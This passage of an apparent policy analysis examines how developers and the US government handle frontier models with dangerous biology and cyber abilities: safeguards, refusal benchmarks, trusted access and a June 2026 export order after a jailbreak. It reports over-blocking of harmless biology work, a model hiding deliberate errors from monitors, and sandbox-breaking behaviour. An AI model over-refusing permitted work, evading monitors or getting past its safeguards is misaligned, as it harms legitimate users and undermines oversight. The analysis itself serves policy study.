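When the cautious company declares a crossing, it is right only half the time, but it is quite reliable when it declares no crossing. A crossing declared by the other company is strong evidence that the model has the ability, but when that company declares no crossing, there is still nearly a one in five chance that the model has it. At the 5% break-even chance from the earlier example, a government should want protections in every case except when the cautious company declares no crossing.

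CB-1 findings and OpenAI's High ratings in biology mostly follow the cautious rule. They justify requiring safeguards and paying for better tests, but they do not prove that beginners can now make weapons. OpenAI's September finding on Astra deserves more weight because the model had produced working attacks.

Anthropic comes close to waiting for proof before it finds that a model has crossed CB-2, so its findings of no crossing are a poor reason for a government to relax, especially when the company itself places the model near the threshold. The government should ask for the company's estimate of *p* as well as the yes or no. "Some uncertainty" could mean 3% or 40%, and with a break-even chance of 5% those figures call for opposite decisions.

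## What developers do after a crossing

Once a model has crossed a threshold, its developer tries to keep the dangerous ability from people who would misuse it while keeping the model useful to everyone else. The developer trains the model to refuse some requests, adds classifiers, monitors accounts, secures the weights, limits what its own staff can do, and gives vetted customers a less restricted version. These measures overlap because each of them sometimes fails. Each also has drawbacks, which often affect people who meant no harm.

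Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos share the same weights and differ only in their safeguards, so comparing them makes it easier to see how safeguards affect performance. *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's September 2026 announcement of Fable 5's successor, reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on a coding test and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic ran Fable with its public safeguards on, so a weaker model took over whenever they were triggered. The safeguards therefore probably lower scores by a few points even on a general coding test.

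### Refusal training and classifiers

In refusal training, a developer gives the model dangerous requests and rewards it for declining them. The training applies in every product the developer builds on the model, without a second system running alongside. The main drawback is that the model can learn to refuse too much, including harmless questions from nurses and students.

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. This restricts the public less than a model that is strict with everyone, but people whom OpenAI has flagged by mistake get a worse product. The company's overview of these measures mentions no way to contest a flag. OpenAI also retests old jailbreaks on each new model. It reports that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones.

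Refusal training can be patchy. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only about 2% of hazardous requests with its outer classifiers off. Classifiers are meant to catch what the model fails to refuse. Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, which means training a rival model on Fable's answers. When a classifier redirects a request to Claude Opus, the user sees a notice. Anthropic prefers this "fallback" to a refusal because the user still gets a fairly good answer.

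The fallback also makes sense because most people who set off a classifier are innocent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one biology session in 100,000 comes from someone planning serious harm, and that the classifier catches 99% of those sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In ten million sessions, it would catch 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and flag almost 100,000 harmless ones. With about a thousand false alarms for every real one, a company can't sensibly close an account because of a single flag.

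Classifiers that do well in testing before launch can still be bypassed afterwards. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak in Fable 5 without finding one, and one of Anthropic's partners tried 30 publicly known techniques and got no harmful answers to single requests about cyberattacks. Within about three weeks, however, Anthropic had suspended and restored both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a jailbreak led the US government to impose export controls. That jailbreak may have been narrower than the universal one the testers were looking for. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the models returned with a new classifier that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases".

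### What the blocks cost biologists

At launch, the classifiers fired in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions on average. That figure is low mainly because most people don't ask about biology or hacking. If biologists accounted for 1% of sessions, the classifiers could have interrupted all of those sessions and added only one percentage point to the average.

Anthropic at first blocked almost all biology requests to Fable 5. Constantin reported that the over-blocking became a "running joke", with one user complaining that the model wouldn't explain how babies are made. Other users found that a harmless request could stop a session halfway through a task.

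The loss was more serious for people who design drugs. Many medicines work by attaching to a target in the body, and researchers usually have to try many designs to find one that does. According to Anthropic, nearly 50% of the designs Mythos 5.1 produced for 12 targets worked, compared with 10% to 15% typically in the field. Fable users can't get this help directly, because the public safeguards send molecular design to an Opus model.

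Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends the broad blocks as a way to avoid holding back the whole model for weeks or months until the company had a more precise classifier. This is a fairly good argument. Biologists had Opus either way, so until August the blocks left them in roughly the same position as a delay would have, and everyone else got the new model sooner.

Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate permitted from restricted requests. It asked inside and outside experts for comments, made new training examples from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still flagged harmful and dual-use research. These changes produced the August cut of about 85% in biology fallbacks. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology now mostly get through, but dual-use research does not.

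Roughly 85% of Anthropic's original biology fallbacks were unnecessary by its own later standard, assuming it kept blocking everything it considers dangerous. In September it described the result slightly differently, as an 85% drop in blocks on harmless elementary biology and medical questions. A professional virologist would have noticed much less improvement than either figure suggests.

| Date in 2026 | Change to Fable | Effect Anthropic reported | What Fable still redirected |
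|---|---|---|---|
| June | Launch of Fable 5 | Fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions | Cybersecurity, most biology and chemistry, suspected distillation |
| July | New classifier after the jailbreak | That technique blocked in over 99% of cases | The same areas |
| August | Narrower biology rules | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Virology, toxicology, molecular design |
| September | Fable 5.1, with narrower cyber rules | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per coding session | Exploit writing, penetration testing, scanning of compiled programs |
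| November | Fable 5.2 | 55% fewer blocked requests in early tests | Restricted cyber and biology work |

The September change let Fable 5.1 look for software flaws but not write exploits for them, a sensible limit because it mainly helps defenders.

A drop in blocks could mean that a classifier has become more accurate or that the company is accepting more risk. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Anthropic's assurance that the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as strong as before, but the 55% figure alone can't confirm this. An outsider would need to send the same hazardous requests to both versions and compare how many got through.

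Fallbacks also protect the public only while the second model is clearly weaker. Anthropic reported in September that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in biological and chemical tests. Routing a virology question from Fable to Opus 5.5 therefore adds little protection unless Opus has strong safeguards of its own. As the cheaper models improve, Anthropic will have to add safeguards to them as well or keep an old model running for fallbacks.

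### How accurately models refuse

Outside comparisons can show when a company has loosened its safeguards too far. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* compares refusals across 52 models from ten major developers, including models from 2022 and 2026. Fifteen experts with PhD-level knowledge wrote the 542 prompts by hand and approved them by consensus over three rounds.

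| Group of prompts | Number | What a model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Information that could contribute to a catastrophe | 249 | Refuse everyone |
| Dual-use research | 149 | Refuse the public, answer verified researchers |
| Harmless biology, some of it close to the line | 144 | Answer everyone |

Refusal rates for hazardous prompts varied widely. The least cautious model refused fewer than 10% of the first two groups, and the most cautious refused nearly all of them. A few closed models refused the most, while every open-weight model refused fewer than half. Most models answered nearly all the harmless prompts. The lowest score was 75%, from a model that wrongly refused 36 of the 144.

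The more cautious models refused somewhat more of the harmless prompts, but mostly ones near the line between harmless and hazardous. SecureBio therefore thinks developers could avoid many of these mistakes by defining that line better. Some evidence already supports this. When Google added refusals to its developer service, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of hazardous prompts rose by almost 30%, and it answered just as many harmless ones.

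Gemini's change happened during the three months SecureBio spent finishing the study. Over the same period, GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 became more permissive on hazardous prompts, while Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed. A government that tests a model only at release could therefore be relying on safeguards that the company has since altered, perhaps without telling anyone. Repeating such a test monthly would cost far less than a laboratory trial.

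BioTIER measures whether a model refuses but does not yet grade the quality of its answers, so a fallback from Fable to a weaker model could score the same as a full answer. This may be one reason SecureBio found over-refusal to be uncommon while Fable's users complained about it so much. BioTIER's prompts are all in English, and it does not yet test resistance to jailbreaks, so a model that refuses nearly 100% of direct questions may do much worse against someone determined to get around its safeguards.

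### Watching accounts

Account monitoring helps stop users who keep trying to get past a classifier. If the classifier blocks 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But dozens of blocked requests from one account are easy to notice, and the company can close the account long before the hundredth attempt.

To look for such patterns, a company has to keep the conversations. In June, Anthropic required all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and any later models that are as capable to be stored for 30 days, even for business customers. It promised to use the data only for safety, to log every time an employee looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

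This reduces privacy for businesses with confidential data. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* advised companies that "safety monitoring" and "potential government visibility" had become adjacent concepts. A hospital or law firm that has promised clients that no outside supplier will keep their information could hardly use Fable 5 without breaking that promise.

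By September, Anthropic had loosened its data retention policy. It announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system developed with more than 100 customers, in which the customer stores the data in its own cloud and normally does any human review itself. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with no data retention. Classifiers can still stop a request as it arrives, but Anthropic is less likely to notice an attack spread over many requests, which was its reason for keeping the data. Customer review should work well against a thief using a stolen password, but it will work less well when the person misusing the model would also be the reviewer.

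OpenAI also monitors Astra for a different danger, that the model itself will do something nobody authorised. A second system checks for this whenever Astra uses tools for a customer, which OpenAI says takes significant computing power. The overview deals mainly with cyberattacks and misbehaviour by the model, but Astra's High rating in biology also obliges the company to have safeguards against biological misuse.

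### The scientists Anthropic blocked

On 10 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. The announcement is some of the most direct public evidence that the concern about biological misuse involves real users.

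The cases do not establish that any of these scientists wanted a weapon, since a researcher growing a pathogen for a vaccine may ask many of the same questions as one growing it for a weapon. The cases also do not establish that Claude gave the scientists any uplift. To judge either point, someone would need to see the conversations and know who the scientists were and what their laboratories were doing.

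The cases show that monitoring catches some worrying use, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much it misses. The number of detected cases could be the same whether the company catches nine in ten such users or one in twenty. One way to estimate the detection rate would be to have authorised testers imitate suspicious users, without telling the monitoring team, and count how many the team notices.

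The people Anthropic blocked in these cases were scientists, whom a trusted-access programme for biology is meant to admit. Some of them might have passed vetting that checked mainly for a degree and a job at a real laboratory.

### Guarding the weights and limiting staff

None of the safeguards described so far helps much if someone steals the weights. Fable's weights are as sensitive as Mythos's because they are the same file. Anthropic sells Fable through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly, so the security of the weights presumably depends partly on those companies.

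RAND's scale for securing model weights runs from level 1, which should stop amateurs, to level 5, which should stop the most capable states. Level 4 is meant to withstand routine operations by those states, and Anthropic thinks the whole industry would probably need it for models past CB-2. Each step up is expensive, and it slows research because engineers have to work through fewer and more closely watched machines.

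OpenAI introduced stricter isolation for Astra and similar models and now encrypts their checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. Someone who stole an encrypted copy would also need the key to use it. Encryption protects stored copies better than running ones, because a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to use them. Isolation is meant to protect the machines that run the decrypted model.

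A competitor can also use distillation to copy some of a model's ability without stealing the weights. It asks the model a huge number of questions, often through thousands of fake accounts, and trains its own model on the answers. The copy lacks the safeguards built around the original, and its owner may publish it. Anthropic's distillation classifier is meant to prevent this, and in September the company also blocked a common technique for extracting the model's hidden reasoning. That change will eventually break a small number of customers' software.

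Staff need limits too, because they often use a model before its public safeguards are finished. OpenAI now monitors everything Astra does inside the company, including its written reasoning, and requires the model to pass an alignment test before staff can use it. Such a test can delay the company's own researchers. Monitoring written reasoning has become less reliable, because Astra can hide deliberate errors from monitors when told to.

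For eleven months, Anthropic applied weaker biological controls to users of its contractor platforms than to public customers, which showed how easily a company can overlook this kind of use.

### How trusted access works

Some of the requests that Fable redirects are among the most valuable, so developers allow them from selected people. BioTIER takes the same approach with its middle group of prompts, which a model should refuse from the public but answer for verified researchers.

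A vaccine laboratory that wants to use Mythos for virology can apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. By November 2026, Anthropic had expanded this programme and its cybersecurity equivalent, and organisations could apply to both.

Anthropic then vets the applicant. The September announcement is aimed at professionals whose work the public restrictions affect, but gives no criteria for judging whether a laboratory is suitable. Two related offers suggest what the company may check. To get a discounted plan for scientists, the head of a research group at a university or nonprofit must verify their position, and can then add the other researchers in the laboratory. For its AI for Science programme, which gives researchers free use of its models, Anthropic also assesses whether the project could speed up something harmful. Neither offer gives access to Mythos. But if the verification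 programme also let the head of a laboratory add colleagues, Anthropic would be relying on that person to know and supervise everyone in the group.

If the laboratory is accepted, it gets the same model as Fable, with biological safeguards designed for professional research. The cyber safeguards stay on, so the laboratory can't use the model to write exploits. Anthropic's 30-day storage rule from June covered Mythos as well as Fable, which would let the company review what an approved user had done. Such review matters more for approved users than for the public because fewer classifiers apply to their use.

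Anthropic at first limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations, so a similar laboratory in Nairobi or Lyon could not have joined in September. The company said it was working with the US government to extend access in the US and abroad. In the meantime, foreign scientists had to use Opus, whatever their credentials.

| Programme | Who it is for | What it unlocks | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | Selected cyber defenders and infrastructure providers | Mythos without its cyber safeguards | Small group that Anthropic expands in consultation with the US government |
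| Cyber Verification Program (Anthropic) | Applicants doing defensive security work | Opus and Sonnet models with fewer cyber safeguards; Mythos added later | Defensive work only |
| Life Sciences Verification Program (Anthropic) | Applicants in professional biology and medicine | Mythos with safeguards adapted to research | Other safeguards stay on; US organisations only at first |
| Trusted Access for Cyber (OpenAI) | Approved cyber defenders, including individuals | A less restricted model for security work | Cybersecurity only |

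Glasswing is the easiest of these to justify. When one of its members fixes a flaw in a browser, everyone who updates the browser benefits. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 went to users who already had Mythos Preview. Anthropic was therefore mostly giving a better tool to organisations it already knew.

The verification programmes have to vet many more applicants, most of whom Anthropic has never dealt with. Liu writes in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* that he had already enrolled in OpenAI's cyber programme when he applied to Anthropic's, and that he found the two similar. If companies recognise each other's checks, honest users will have less paperwork, but one mistaken approval could give the wrong person access to several companies' models.

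In biology, OpenAI offers approved organisations GPT-Rosalind, a model made for life-science research. Anthropic instead lightens the safeguards on its general model. A separate model is easier to restrict to a small group, but offering one does not remove the biological knowledge from the general model, and OpenAI still rates Astra as High.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, proposes managed access to biological AI tools, with stricter checks for more dangerous tools. This approach would suit Fable, which now treats very different requests alike. A chemist checking whether a food additive is toxic needs much less scrutiny than a team redesigning a virus, yet both have to use Opus or join the same programme. But someone has to rank the tools and uses by danger, and companies will want the products they sell ranked near the bottom.

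### The case for leaving it to companies

Developers can reasonably argue that they already do a lot, and do it faster than a regulator could. Anthropic restored its models with a new classifier within a month of launch and greatly reduced biology blocks a month after that. A company also sees how people use its model, which a government ordinarily doesn't, and Anthropic's own monitoring found the scientists. OpenAI accepted a large computing bill to monitor Astra. Both companies have an obvious reason to keep their own models from helping to cause a disaster.

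But this argument works better for classifiers than for vetting. Anyone can test a classifier by sending it requests, and SecureBio does. Applicants rejected by a trusted-access programme have no comparable way to find out whether the decision was reasonable. In the rules for its AI for Science programme, Anthropic calls its decisions "final and binding" and reserves the right to disqualify applicants at its sole discretion. Those terms are acceptable for awarding free credits, but harder to defend when the decision determines who can use one of the best tools for designing medicines.

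Anthropic also has a possible conflict of interest, because it works on early drug design itself while deciding which drug researchers may use its best model. Its protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and in June the company was investigating strong drug candidates for nine of 14 targets. There is no sign that it has turned anyone away to protect its own projects. But it has published no criteria and offers no appeal, so a competitor rejected for that reason would have trouble showing it.

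Companies also lack information that only a state has. A company can confirm that an applicant works at a real institute and has published papers, but it can't know that the police are investigating the applicant or that an intelligence agency believes the institute works for a foreign weapons programme. In August, Anthropic cited the US intelligence community's assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes. Scientists in such programmes may have excellent credentials and a believable civilian project, so they are the applicants a company's checks are least likely to catch.

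The United States already handles a similar problem with dangerous pathogens. Before someone can work with an organism on the government's list of "select agents", the FBI checks them against legal grounds for exclusion, and people who fail can appeal. Even well-vetted users need some monitoring, though. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked with anthrax at a US Army laboratory, sent the letters that killed five people in 2001.

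A government could fill these gaps without running the programmes itself. It could set minimum criteria and create an independent appeals process. For the most dangerous uses, it could also check applicants' names against its own records and tell the company only whether it objects. The company would still judge the science and operate the safeguards.

The name check would be the hardest part to get right. Agencies might object too readily, because they would be blamed for a bad approval but hardly at all for a delayed cure. Scientists rejected on secret evidence can't answer it, so whoever hears their appeals would need to see it. Other countries would need their own arrangement, because a US check would reveal little about their scientists and would let the US government decide which foreign laboratories get the model.

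## Government testing before release and the power to stop one

Governments already test some frontier models before release, mostly because the companies allow it. A testing agreement does not give the government power to stop a release. But in June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export order that led the company to withdraw two models three days after launching them. Since then it has been harder to tell how free a company is to refuse a test.

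### Testing by agreement

CAISI announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tom's Hardware reported that every major US developer of frontier models now takes part, and that CAISI has completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models. By late October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most public documents about its work use the old name.

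NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the May agreements provide for tests before release and for research on AI security. Digital Policy Alert reports in *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) that CAISI can also test models after release, and that developers may give it versions with reduced or no safeguards. Testers need unguarded versions because a misuse threshold concerns what a model can do without its safeguards.

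CAISI also tests safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), CAISI's researchers tried two versions of the model's safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The public heard this from Anthropic, whose product CAISI was testing. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), UK AISI, the US government, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards before the launch. UK AISI has published some of its own results on other models, such as Mythos Preview's attack on a simulated company, so outsiders have some evidence that did not come through a developer.

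How much a tester can publish depends on the terms it accepted for access to the model. Under the US executive order of 2 June, a developer that gives the government early access can expect confidentiality and nondisclosure rules. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" and have no duty to tell the public anything.

CAISI's best-documented work on non-software weapons concerns chemistry. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that Scale had tested about 30 frontier models on it. They typically answered half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67%. Models usually answered even when they identified a question as having both good and harmful uses, and they were no more likely to refuse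 when the risk was high and the benefit low.

A Scale executive told FedScoop that Scale asked the government where to begin, and the government chose chemistry. The partnership began in February 2025 and took 20 months to produce its first benchmark, DualChem. Scale says it could now do the same in any other field, and the second benchmark would presumably be quicker. But if a biology benchmark also took 20 months and work began in December 2026, it would arrive in August 2028. Like other question sets, DualChem does not measure uplift directly. Its main advantage is that Scale has kept the questions private, so models cannot have memorised them.

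### The order of 2 June

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, ten days before the Commerce Department intervened. Most of it concerns defending computer systems. Section 2 directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. It also directs officials to help smaller operators, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get good defensive tools. Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

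Section 3 covers the release of new models. Under clause (a), officials build a classified set of tests for cyber ability. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and codebreaking, then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Unlike with company thresholds, the developer neither writes the definition nor makes the final judgement.

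Under clause (b), officials are to design a voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". The period ends when those partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. A company that starts with a small group of defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, could therefore show a model to the government months before general release.

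Thirty days is long enough for most cyber tests. Astra produced a working attack on a current browser in 41 hours. Thirty days would also be long enough for a written planning trial in biology, but not for a laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, which ran for eight weeks. If the government added biology to the framework, it would need a longer testing period or have to rely on laboratory results from earlier models.

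The same clause lets developers and officials choose the trusted partners together, but includes no way to settle a disagreement. In July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, cited two people who said the administration was now deciding which organisations got the latest models. A White House official replied that the administration does not approve private companies' releases. Both accounts could be true, since choosing early recipients is different from approving a general release. But when a model goes only to selected partners, as Mythos does, whoever chooses the partners also controls the release.

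In clause (c), Trump states that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This only prevents agencies from using section 3 as the basis for a licensing system, because section 5 preserves whatever powers they have under other laws. Section 5 also bars anyone from enforcing the order in court, so a company could not sue the government for violating clause (c).

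The order does not mention biology, so it would not cover a model that could replace a world-leading weapons scientist but was mediocre at hacking, however dangerous its developer considered it. This gap may be small for general models, since the strongest ones, such as Astra, tend to be good at both biology and hacking. It could be larger for specialised models such as OpenAI's life-science model, GPT-Rosalind, which might fall well short of a cyber threshold.

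Officials finished the framework roughly on time. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported on 3 August that, according to a White House official, the administration had settled the details of tests to measure hacking ability. The official did not explain how the government would report results or which measures it would use. A few days earlier, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) had listed several open questions, including what counts as a frontier model and whether the framework was really voluntary. The White House had still not published the framework by September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026), so outsiders had to judge how voluntary it was from what had happened to Anthropic.

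### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, which sells Claude models to its own customers, found a way past some of Fable's cyber safeguards, and Amazon reported this to the government. The administration says Anthropic then failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted.

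At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it failed to comply (Bloomberg report carried by News Times, 2026). The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models, according to a copy of the letter obtained by Reuters (Kim, 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*). He did not describe the flaw that had prompted the letter.

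Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. It kept its other models available.

The government restored access to the models in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that talks had made "significant progress" and exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Bove reports that the list covered over 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable remained unavailable, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

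On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The government had not issued OpenAI an export order, but had asked it to limit the release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to the public the next day. Sobhan (2026) reported the terms in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, citing a letter that Reuters had seen. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments or if circumstances changed.

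Anthropic says it promised government testers early access to important new models and their safeguards, with company staff working alongside them. It also promised to notify officials quickly of serious jailbreaks, provide computing power for government research, and work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard. The early access applies to models that advance the frontier "in areas relevant to national security". That is broader than the order's cyber threshold and could easily include biology, so the settlement may allow biological tests that the order never mentioned.

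### Using export law to control a model

Export controls let the US government require a licence before anyone sends sensitive goods or knowledge abroad. They can also apply inside the country. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to the engineer's home country.

Lutnick used an "is-informed letter", which tells a single company that it needs a licence for something it could previously do freely. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department often sends such letters privately to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters usually concern particular customers, whereas the letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national in the world.

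Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern. Mayer Brown thinks public facts gave some support to that concern, since the models can reportedly attack software. But the firm knows of no precedent for using such a risk to require licences for people from every country.

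The harder legal question is whether using a model over the internet is an export. A customer who asks Fable a question receives an answer, while the weights stay on a server. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department published opinions that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. When Lutnick wrote his letter, those opinions were still on the department's website, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. The bill's sponsors presumably thought the department lacked that power.

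Mayer Brown also points out that the law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and that Lutnick did not identify that item. A control on Fable's weights would have been much more conventional, since a January 2025 rule had already covered model weights, though the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. But a control on weights alone would not have stopped foreign customers from using the model.

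Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority. The department lifted the controls within weeks, so a court may find nothing left to decide. Officials could then impose similar controls again without a ruling on whether they have the authority to do so.

The government might have a stronger legal argument in biology. Just Security notes that the 2018 act allows is-informed letters for activities that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction, and a CB-2 finding would be fairly good evidence of that. But the doubt about remote access would remain. Export law would also be a poor fit because it restricts foreigners, while a person with basic training who wants to make a known weapon could just as well be American. In June, Americans lost access only because Anthropic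 could not tell them apart from everyone else. If companies learn to check nationality, a similar order would still let would-be attackers who are American use the model.

### Whether the crossing caused the order

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 crossed CB-1 when Anthropic launched them, three days before the order. But CB-1 covers biological and chemical weapons, and the publicly known concern behind the order was about software. Anthropic had no cyber threshold, and the NSA's threshold was not due until August.

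Earlier crossings had not led to anything similar. OpenAI had declared its first High rating in biology almost a year before, and Mayer Brown calls the June action unprecedented. In September, OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra on general sale even though it had rated the model Critical in cybersecurity, a more serious crossing. The CB-1 crossing therefore almost certainly did not cause the order that followed it.

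The immediate cause was a reported failure of safeguards. The model's ability still mattered, because a jailbreak of a weak chatbot would not have prompted such a letter. The main factual dispute is how much of that ability the jailbreak exposed. According to press reports summarised by Mayer Brown, the company that alerted officials feared the jailbreak gave access to the model's unrestricted cyber abilities, including finding zero-days and writing exploits for them. Anthropic denies this. When Anthropic tried the reported tasks on other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

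If Anthropic is right, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost no extra help, because a cheaper model would have done as well without any jailbreak. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion. CAISI reportedly praised the original safeguards, which supports the conclusion, but that report also comes from Anthropic. The government has not published its own evidence.

A political explanation is therefore possible. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Just Security reports speculation that the administration was targeting Anthropic, and finds it unclear why officials singled out its models. But Amazon's warning is enough to explain why officials were looking at Fable that week. The earlier dispute may have made them less willing to accept Anthropic's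 assurances, but that doesn't mean they acted out of revenge.

### The case for acting and the damage it did

The best argument for the order is that officials had to decide before they could know how serious the problem was. If the jailbreak had exposed everything Mythos 5 could do, anyone with a Fable account could have been looking for flaws in banks and power grids. Officials could lift a pause after a few weeks, but they might not be able to undo the harm from an attack on a hospital. Congress had passed no law for this situation, and the Commerce Department had a power it could use the same day.

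The order also led Anthropic to agree to more government testing and to train a classifier that blocks the reported technique. The classifier also flags more harmless coding requests. Even Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it objects to doing so without a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The administration has defended itself mainly on national security grounds, saying that hostile actors could have jailbroken the models and that Anthropic did not take the warning seriously. After lifting the controls, Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. On the same day, the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, compared the abilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. If the comparison is right, a voluntary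 30-day preview is very weak protection.

The national security argument supports a brief pause of Fable but is much less convincing for Mythos 5. The organisations that had Mythos 5 were already using it without cyber safeguards, so a way around Fable's safeguards gave them nothing new. Lutnick might still have worried about foreign staff at those organisations, but he exempted such staff two weeks later. In the meantime, people fixing flaws in important software lost their best tool, though Anthropic's older models remained available. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that more than 100 security researchers publicly objected that the ban hampered legitimate defensive work.

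The standard behind the order would also be very hard to meet if it were applied consistently. Anthropic expects any model to have some jailbreaks, and it argues that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases. This is a fair point about narrow jailbreaks, but it would be a bad reason to keep selling a model after someone found a universal jailbreak.

US allies had the least say. Washington exempted US organisations first, so foreign members of Project Glasswing were still waiting when the controls ended. On its face, the order also covered UK AISI's foreign staff, who had helped test Fable's safeguards and could have helped check the fix. Sobhan reported that some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to cut off access a "kill switch".

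*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that such episodes will push other countries to build their own models or rely on open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. That would make misuse harder to prevent, because the open-weight models in SecureBio's comparison refused far fewer hazardous biology prompts than the most cautious closed ones. RUSI's prediction is plausible but hard to test, because governments had many other reasons to want their own AI.

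The power to stop a release may also discourage companies from cooperating with tests. RUSI notes that companies hesitate to give the European Union's AI Office access to their models because it is also their regulator. CAISI now has a similar problem, because it belongs to the department that issued the June order. A company that lends CAISI a model without safeguards may be supplying evidence for an order against itself. Its safest response would be to share as little as the agreement allows, which would make the tests less useful. One remedy would be a published rule on when CAISI passes its findings to the officials who can restrict a release.

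### Licensing without a licence law

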